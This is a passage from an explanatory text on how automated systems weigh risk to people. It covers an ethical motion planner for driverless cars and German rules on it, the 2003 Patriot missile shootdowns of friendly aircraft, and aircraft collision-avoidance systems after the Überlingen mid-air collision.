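Data can show whether the car has applied a rule correctly. If the cyclist's true risk on path A is 0.036, the total risk on that path is 0.046, and even the rule that minimises total risk should choose B. A car following this rule would wrongly choose A because it underestimated the cyclist's risk by 0.006. The correct choice switches from A to B once the cyclist's risk on path A passes 0.035. The rule that protects the worst-off person is equally sensitive to an error in the other direction, and should choose A if the cyclist's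 true risk on that path is below 0.025.

If death is the only harm and H is 1 for both people, the Munich planner's worst-off term would not distinguish between these paths, because the worst possible outcome is the same on both, however much the probabilities differ. If responsibility is also set aside, the choice depends on total risk and inequality. The average risk is 0.020 for A and 0.0225 for B, so the planner would choose B if inequality had more than a sixth of the weight of total risk.

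Too much weight on inequality causes a different problem, because the planner can then choose a path that is worse for both people. Suppose the only alternative to A is a path C, on which the passenger and the cyclist each have a 0.035 chance of dying. Both are at greater risk on C than on A. With equal weights, however, A's total penalty is 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040 and C's is 0.035 + 0 = 0.035, so the planner chooses C.

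This can happen with any number of road users, n. If the safest person's risk rises by a small amount d and nobody else's changes, the average rises by d/n and the inequality term falls by 2d/n. The formula therefore penalises the car for endangering the safest person to no one's benefit only if inequality has less than half the weight of total risk. Above half, it rewards the car for doing so. A designer who wants path B in the first choice but not path C in the second can give inequality between a sixth and a half of the weight of total risk.

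### Simulated tests and later planners

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenes came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers built others by hand to be dangerous. They gave all the principles they tested equal weight and compared the planner with a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test.

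Most risks were close to zero under all three versions, so the comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both versions that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish version, the ethical one greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists and increased the risk to the car's own occupants by a smaller amount. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more.

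The simulated crashes give weaker support. Total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish versions, which Geisslinger and colleagues put down to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the crashes are a more independent test than the risk figures, which come from the same kind of estimate that the planner tries to minimise. The planner should therefore do well on those figures even if the estimates are poor. The optimiser's curse also applies, because the planner picks the path with the lowest estimated risk.

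The estimates also account only for uncertainty about where other road users will go. They assume that the car has detected everyone and located them correctly. In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the software misidentified or mislocated the person, so a formula for dividing risk fairly would have had the wrong inputs.

Later work has tried to account for more of what happens on real roads. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The paper argues that cars need to do more than make ethical choices once a rare emergency has begun. Rare events are difficult for this method because the software encounters few serious collisions unless its designers arrange for more.

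The same paper describes an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority. It reduces the risk to the first group as far as possible, then the risk to the second, and so on. If cyclists ranked first, it would choose path B. Applied literally, the rule would also select B if the passenger's risk there were 0.5, because no risk to a lower-ranked group can outweigh even a small reduction in risk to a higher-ranked one.

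*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) examines whose information the planner should use. The planner has the car's intended path, but a pedestrian has to guess it, so a manoeuvre that is safe by the car's calculation can look dangerous from the pavement. The planner in this paper can minimise risk from any road user's point of view. The researchers find that these risks generally differ from the risk calculated from the car's point of view, and that reducing one may increase another. Their car also drives more cautiously when its plans are hard for others to predict. That seems a useful addition to the Munich formula, because people who misread a car's plans may step into its path.

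### What German rules allow

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing rules for such choices. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a bishop, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. The ninth prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, with the qualification that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

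The last two parts of that rule seem to conflict. The Commission's explanation depends on when someone makes the decision. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected an aviation security law, ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a member of the Commission explains how automated driving differs. The passengers on a hijacked plane are people the authorities can identify, whereas a programmer who writes a general rule to reduce casualties does not know who the victims will be.

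The Commission compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Before an accident, the rule is in the interest of everyone, even the person it will later harm. Harsanyi makes a similar argument about people who do not know their positions in the tunnel.

However, the Commission adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure", which minimising total risk will not always do. Someone who sometimes rides in a driverless car and sometimes cycles may gain from a rule that chooses path A, but someone who only cycles faces the 0.030 risk and never the 0.010. The ninth rule also forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. This clearly protects a bystander on the pavement, but it is less clear whether it protects a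 cyclist, who is also using the road.

The Commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them. It thought minimizing deaths would be reasonable in such cases, but called for further study.

Germany's parliament added rules for driverless cars to the country's traffic law in 2021. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as amended to November 2023, requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce damage. If it cannot avoid harming something, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. The law gives no examples of such characteristics, but the English summary by the Library of Congress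 (2021) mentions age, sex, and physical and mental constitution.

The section does not address the number of victims. It neither requires a manufacturer to save five people instead of one nor forbids it, and it does not repeat the Commission's ban on offsetting victims. A planner that minimises total risk and one that protects the worst-off person could both satisfy its wording, although the constitution would still limit both.

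The ban on personal characteristics is easier to apply to how the software values lives than to how it predicts harm. An 80-year-old pedestrian is more likely than a 20-year-old to die in the same collision, so a harm model that ignores age underestimates the danger to the older person. Including age would give the 80-year-old more protection if the car counted every death equally. It is unclear whether the law would allow this, because the software would treat people differently by age without valuing their lives differently. The ventilator and liver scores raised the same problem.

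German law also provides for a human supervisor, who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre the car proposes. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor prescribes. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and bring itself to a safe stop.

### Asking the public

Geisslinger and colleagues want the public to help choose the weights. The best-known attempt to find out what the public thinks is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018. Each session showed participants 13 illustrated dilemmas in which a driverless car could not stop and had to kill one of two groups. The groups differed in nine respects, including their size, age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

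The survey collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by country, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers and did not represent their countries' populations. A German manufacturer could follow the first preference and perhaps the second, but the Commission and the traffic law rule out the third.

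Roff objects that the deaths in trolley cases are certain, while a real car compares small probabilities. Krügel cites several critics who make the same point. Someone who would save five people rather than one also has good reason to prefer fewer expected deaths. But their answer to a trolley case does not indicate how much extra risk a passenger should accept to protect a cyclist, which a designer needs to know to choose between paths A and B.

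In Krügel's own survey, people presented with risks had preferences that differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them at all costs, so this willingness is encouraging for planners like the Munich one. But people may be less willing when they are buying a car.

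In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), the transport researcher Noah Goodall worries that the public will see the trolley problem as the only ethical question about driverless cars and dismiss the subject as far-fetched. He proposes treating the ethics of driving as risk management instead, with examples that involve uncertainty and a chance of a crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, for instance, might have a lorry on one side and a motorcycle on the other. If it moves away from the lorry to protect its passengers, it leaves the motorcyclist less room. Nobody is likely to be hurt on any one occasion, but a fleet repeats the choice millions of times.

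Trolley cases can still help with narrower questions, such as whether a person's age should count at all. If age should not count when deaths are certain, it is hard to see why it should count when they are unlikely. To set the size of a weight or a cap, designers need the kind of cases Goodall recommends.

### Bans on killing and small probabilities

Some people would rather not add up risks to different people. The Commission holds that it is always wrong for an autonomous vehicle to kill or seriously injure a person, and many moral theories contain a similar ban that no amount of good can override. A car that follows such a ban still needs a rule for situations in which it might kill someone.

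*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three rules for when the ban applies and finds a problem with each. If the ban applied whenever the probability of breaking it was above zero, no car could leave its garage, because every journey has some chance of killing someone. If it applied only when the probability was 1, it would almost never apply, and a car could weigh a 99% chance of killing a pedestrian against its passengers' convenience. The third rule sets a threshold between 0 and 1, above which the ban is absolute and below which good consequences can justify the risk.

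Risk thresholds produce contradictions when actions combine. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, and a car carrying a patient to hospital has to overtake two cyclists. Each manoeuvre has a 0.0009 chance of killing the cyclist, so each is permissible whether or not the car makes the other. Together they have about a 0.0018 chance of killing someone, which is above the limit, so the car may overtake either cyclist but not both. Huemer thinks that if two actions are each right whether or not the other is done, doing both should be right.

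The cap in the Munich planner has a similar weakness. The planner checks one path at a time and then plans again. If the cap were a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious injury, a car that stayed just under it in 1,000 separate manoeuvres would have about a 1% chance of seriously injuring someone, even though the cap would forbid a single manoeuvre with that much risk. A planner that adds up risks avoids this inconsistency because two small risks count as much separately as they do together.

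One reply from defenders of absolute bans is to prohibit only intentional killing. Overtaking a cyclist is not an attempt to kill him, so even a ban with no tolerance for intentional killing would allow ordinary driving. Huemer objects that people cannot be completely certain of their own intentions. He also points out that such bans usually protect only the innocent, so a decision-maker who is unsure whether someone is innocent still needs a probability. The responsibility term in the Munich formula would also need a probability whenever it was uncertain who had caused the danger.

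In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney answers the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. He imagines a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise ranks above any ordinary benefit, and breaking one ranks below any ordinary loss. If p is the probability that the man promised, helping has probability p of being the best possible result and is otherwise mildly worthwhile. Going to the game has probability p of breaking a promise and is otherwise enjoyable. Once p reaches 0.5, helping is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, so choosing the game makes no sense, whatever the man's attitude to risk.

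This gives a reason for a threshold of 0.5 in the simplest case, but that is a very high probability of killing someone. Paths A and B are both far below it, so a ban with that threshold would not help choose between them. Tarsney also offers an answer, which he admits is imperfect, to the problem of combined actions.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that bans protect individual people, so there is no reason to add up risks to different people. On this view, the car may overtake both cyclists, because neither faces more than a 0.0009 chance of death. The reply works for two cyclists and one car. It works less well when a thousand cars overtake one cyclist, since all of those risks fall on the same person. It also gives little reason to object to a fleet that overtakes ten million cyclists with a one-in-a-million risk of death each time. No single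 manoeuvre breaks the rule, but about ten of the cyclists will die.

Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes this as a way for absolute theories to give guidance under risk. Ignoring them would let cars drive, but it makes the fleet's ten deaths harder to justify, because the software had treated the risk behind each death as zero. Engineers could also bring almost any danger below the limit by dividing a journey into short enough steps.

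An absolute ban works better when it applies to the software's inputs. Engineers can exclude age and sex from a planner's inputs without deciding what probability of death is acceptable, and inspectors can confirm the exclusion by reading a written formula like the Munich one. Software that learns from examples is harder to check, because it might treat children and adults differently based on their height even if nobody gave it their ages.

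## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by written rules and fires missiles at the ones it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Patriot applied classification rules that programmers had written before the war, and its crews followed a set firing procedure. Those rules and that procedure determined the trade-off between the safety of troops on the ground and that of aircrews overhead. The Munich planner calculates risk, but the published investigations do not describe Patriot calculating expected deaths.

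### From radar track to launch

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries were meant to stop tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range rockets that Iraq fired at coalition forces. They had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

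A battery's radar detects an object, and its software classifies it by speed, flight path and other characteristics. The crew can add outside information before the decision whether to fire. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes. The operator takes part in the firing decision in semi-automatic mode ("in the loop"), while in automatic mode the battery fires unless someone stops it ("on the loop"). In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

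*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. For Safeguard, a false alarm mattered less than a miss, which could let a nuclear warhead through. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that it shares with friendly planes. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. Afterwards the Army came to rely on the mode, despite anecdotal reports that batteries had nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

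### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado with a crew of two was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired at the object after getting no reply to an identification signal.

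The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

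Both the battery and the aircraft contributed to the lack of a reply. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signals in several modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 signals, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches during the flight. Aircrews could follow the procedures for flying without IFF only if they knew it had failed.

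According to the inquiry, a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The software already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a crew that saw the missile symbol and then found no reply was partly counting the same evidence twice.

The crew also had little chance of learning about the Tornado from anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly plane with a broken transponder. The planners who set the Tornado's route home had not considered where the batteries were.

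American investigators put more weight on the transponder than the British inquiry did. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes.

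### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a plane for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles,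 which killed the plane's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account. He says the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars or other equipment. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. When the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the missile, it detected the F/A-18 instead.

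In all the accounts, people believed a ballistic missile was coming, but the accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. Hawley, who later led the Army's study of the human errors involved, explains how radar operators could have mistaken a jet for something much faster. Central Command's summary does not explain this. The Defense Science Board cautions that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. If Hawley is right, the precaution added after the Tornado was shot down failed because the officer had forgotten, or never knew, that making a launcher ready was the same as approving the shot.

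An Army board recommended reprimanding that officer because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

### Why most missile labels can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if real missiles are rare enough. Suppose that 1 radar track in 1,000 is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. The software correctly labels 99% of the missiles, but also labels 1% of the aircraft as missiles. Over 100,000 tracks, it would correctly identify 99 missiles and mislabel 999 friendly aircraft, so about 91% of its alarms would be false.

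| | Tracks | Labelled as missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 100 | 99 |
| Aircraft | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 missile labels, about 9%, are right. A crew told that the software is 99% accurate might expect 99% of its missile labels to be right, but that would be true only if missiles and aircraft were equally common.

Missiles were even rarer in the real war. The Defense Science Board compares about 41,000 coalition flights with nine ballistic missile engagements, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With the same invented error rates and one track per flight, the software would have labelled about 410 aircraft as missiles, and only about 2% of its missile labels would have been right. For half of those labels to be right, the software could mislabel no more than about 1 flight in 4,600.

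The batteries shot down two aircraft, so either the software made far fewer errors than this or crews and commanders caught most of them. The public summaries give only the number of launches, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Some false labels certainly appeared on screens without causing a death. A press account in the AI Incident Database describes operators who saw incoming ballistic missiles that sometimes did not exist.

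One flight could also pass several batteries. The Board estimates that the roughly 60 deployed batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two fatal errors would be a rate of one in a million. A trial with 10,000 such observations would have about a 1% chance of revealing an error, so the Army could have tested the system extensively and found nothing wrong.

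Missiles were also so rare relative to aircraft that a silent transponder was not enough to identify one. The Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Suppose that 10% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and enemy missiles never reply. Silence then raises the odds that a track is a missile only tenfold. With 1 missile for every 4,600 aircraft, a silent track is still 460 times as likely to be an aircraft as a missile, before considering its speed or path.

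Agreement between batteries can mislead in a similar way. In the example with 1 missile per 1,000 tracks, a second battery that also reports a missile raises the probability from 9% to 91% if its errors are independent of the first battery's. If both batteries always make the same errors, the probability stays at 9%. Batteries that run the same software and cover the same airspace probably share many errors. The officers who grew more confident as reports came in over Karbala were justified only if the reports were at least partly independent.

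### Why the power to veto did not save the aircraft

The Patriot crew had a minute in which they could have cancelled the launch that killed the Tornado's crew, but they had no good reason to do so. They knew that the software had classified the track as an anti-radiation missile and that the object had not replied. They did not have the Mode 1 codes or a direct link to headquarters, and they did not know the Tornado's route. Any of these might have given them reason to doubt the classification.

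The operators saw a missile symbol on the screen. The symbol showed the software's classification, but not how certain the classification was or that the criteria were broad enough to include a descending jet. The Defense Science Board lists the displays, software and operating procedures among the features that were poorly suited to the war.

Training made Patriot crews less likely to veto an engagement. The Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises concentrated on recognising generic threats and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991, and judged them by how well they carried out drills. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

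Long quiet periods made the job harder. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do it reliably. An operator who has spent hours watching the software work has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening and decide what to do before a missile arrives. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

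Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot made the same kind of mistake. A Patriot radar locked on to his aircraft, and he launched a missile at the radar because he believed that an Iraqi battery was about to fire at him. No automated system made the decision for him, but like the Patriot crew, he had only seconds to respond to a warning that he had been trained to act on.

### What hesitation would have cost

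A crew that waits may lose the chance to stop a real missile. The Defense Science Board credits Patriot with eight definite interceptions and one probable one in nine attempts, and reports that none of the nine Iraqi missiles caused deaths or damage. The batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where those were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

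Nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed. It was probably more than three, since commanders also feared chemical warheads, and in that case the batteries saved more lives than they took. But this compares Patriot with having no defence at all, and it would be fairer to compare it with the same batteries under better rules.

In the Tornado case, better rules would apparently not have weakened the defense against missiles. Central Command identified the weapons Iraq had fired as two types of ballistic missile, FROG rockets, and a cruise missile. If that list was complete, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, and every classification of a target as one was wrong. Crews could not have known this in advance, but a narrower definition of anti-radiation missiles, based on Iraq's arsenal, would not have let any ballistic missiles through.

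The Tornado's crew might also have lived if the battery had waited. The British inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. Whether waiting is worth the risk depends on how likely the software's classification is to be right, just as the choice to test a patient before treating depends on how likely the disease is in Pauker and Kassirer's two-threshold model.

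Suppose a real missile would kill ten soldiers and a launch at a friendly plane always kills its crew of two. An immediate shot stops a real missile 90% of the time. If the battery crew waits 20 seconds, this falls to 80%, but the system corrects nine out of ten false labels in that time. The table gives the expected net number of lives saved compared with never firing.

| Share of missile labels that are right | Fire at once | Wait 20 seconds, then fire if the label remains |
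|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.78 | −0.04 |
| 9% | −1.01 | +0.54 |
| 95% | +8.45 | +7.59 |

With these figures, the crew should wait if the label has between about a 2.4% and a 64% chance of being right. Above 64%, waiting loses more lives than it saves, and below 2.4%, the crew should not fire even after waiting. Firing early made sense for the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers expected, when most labels would be right and there would be few friendly planes. In Iraq, the same procedure applied even though the sky was full of coalition aircraft. Uber's one-second pause before braking was the opposite mistake, because almost no time was left by then.

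In a mass attack, even a well-trained crew may be unable to approve each interception. Hawley is otherwise sceptical of the automatic mode but accepts that such attacks require it. He worries about crews trusting the software too little as well as too much, because operators who insist on checking every target could let missiles through.

### What the military changed

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. The batteries fired no more missiles in the war. Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping, so the restriction did no harm. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

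The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into transponder failures and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft's IFF should be checked after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit should show a warning for every type of IFF failure. With such a warning, the Tornado's crew would have known that they needed the procedure for flying without IFF, though the inquiry found the instructions for that procedure misleading.

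The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair Mode 4, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and share radar information between units. It also recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control over Patriot. The Board recognised that more control would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the operators also had better information.

The Army added oversight to the firing decision and put cases like those of 2003 into its training. It also taught crews to question and check the software's classifications. Hawley thinks accepting that the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But the Army barely lengthened the training and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

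Similar losses have happened with other weapons. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on a refuelling mission and nearly hit another. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy's investigators blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the ship, meaning colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

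### Rules on human judgement in late 2026

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. American air defence units had already worked for about two decades under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says nobody clearly defined that requirement, and that officials could consider it met with little more than a person at the controls.

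The United States opposes new binding international rules because it considers existing law sufficient. Countries have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts worked on possible rules from 2024 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, thought the report understated the progress but gave countries enough to start negotiating (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

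Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the parties to the convention gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed stronger terms. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but the convention's consensus rule lets any one country block a decision. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called it a delay.

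The wording on human judgement is still open to interpretation. The experts' earlier draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would have barred countries from acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. When the experts finished their report, Turkey told the United Nations meeting that the report's references to judgement and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

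On Turkey's reading, a Patriot battery in automatic mode could comply as long as someone supervised it. A stricter rule requiring a person to approve every launch might not have saved the Tornado either, because the crew considered the track and chose to fire, according to the British inquiry. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. The second ban would not cover Patriot, because it targets missiles and aircraft. The first might cover it, depending on how predictable a weapon must be. To protect friendly aircrews, the rules would also have to cover matters such as how broadly the software defines a threat, whether the battery has current IFF codes and whether its crew can reach headquarters.

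## Collision avoidance in aircraft

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted incorrect information from its system. Nearly nine months earlier, 71 people died over southern Germany after an airline crew followed a human controller's instruction instead of the correct one from the aircraft's collision avoidance system.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry, advises pilots but does not fly the plane. It follows fixed rules rather than calculating expected costs. A newer system, ACAS X, chooses its advice by minimising expected cost. In simulations it prevents more collisions than TCAS with fewer needless alerts, but the airliner version had not entered service by January 2026, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

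### How TCAS chooses its advice

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the next steps. The software extends each aircraft's path in a straight line to estimate when the two will be closest and how far apart they will be. If the other aircraft could become a threat, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic", a traffic advisory that prompts the pilots to look for it and get ready to act.

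If both the time and the distance are short, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". It never advises a turn. To choose the direction, the software models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks whichever leaves more room. It then selects the gentlest rate that gives enough separation.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that they do not send both crews the same way. If they pick incompatible directions at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number must reverse its advice.

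### Überlingen, July 2002

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, on courses that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

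| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that the advice is to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
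| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right, though it is on the left |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had already decided to descend when they received the advice to climb. The pilot then hesitated and briefly pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but he pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend.

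BFU lists two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS advice. It also blames the Swiss air navigation company, which for years had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided, so it would have passed under the Boeing. If the Tupolev had instead stayed level, ignoring both the controller and TCAS, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

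TCAS also had a weakness. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that the collision would not have happened if the system had detected the Tupolev's descent and changed the Boeing's advice to a climb. Engineers later modified the software to handle this situation.

### Why the advisory takes priority

Before the accident, the rules were unclear about what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. The BFU found them incomplete and partly contradictory, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently.

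International rules now require a pilot to follow a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller has given the opposite instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to manoeuvre until the conflict is over.

The main reason for this rule is that the two TCAS units coordinate their advice, while a controller may not know what either unit has advised. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported its descent only 13 seconds before the collision. Even a controller with good judgement can therefore send one aircraft into the path of another. The rule's benefit depends on everyone following it, as with driving on an agreed side of the road.

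It also leaves a pilot little freedom to correct bad advice. That seems acceptable, since a pilot at night with half a minute left rarely has better information than TCAS about where the other aircraft is and which way it will go. The Tupolev's crew spent more than a minute and a half trying to locate the Boeing before the first alert.

### How ACAS X calculates its advice

Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped develop both TCAS and ACAS X. For ACAS X, its engineers do most of the calculation long before a flight.

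They first divide possible encounters into as many as 10 million states, each describing the positions and speeds of the aircraft. For every state and advisory, a probabilistic model gives the chance of each possible next state. The model allows for some who respond early or late, because radar recordings show that pilots do not always behave as TCAS assumes.

The engineers then assign costs. A near collision has a very large cost and an advisory has a small one, with additional costs for reversing an advisory or asking for a faster climb or descent. The best action in each state is the one with the lowest expected cost:

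J(s) = lowest value, over all actions a, of [ c(s, a) + sum of P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

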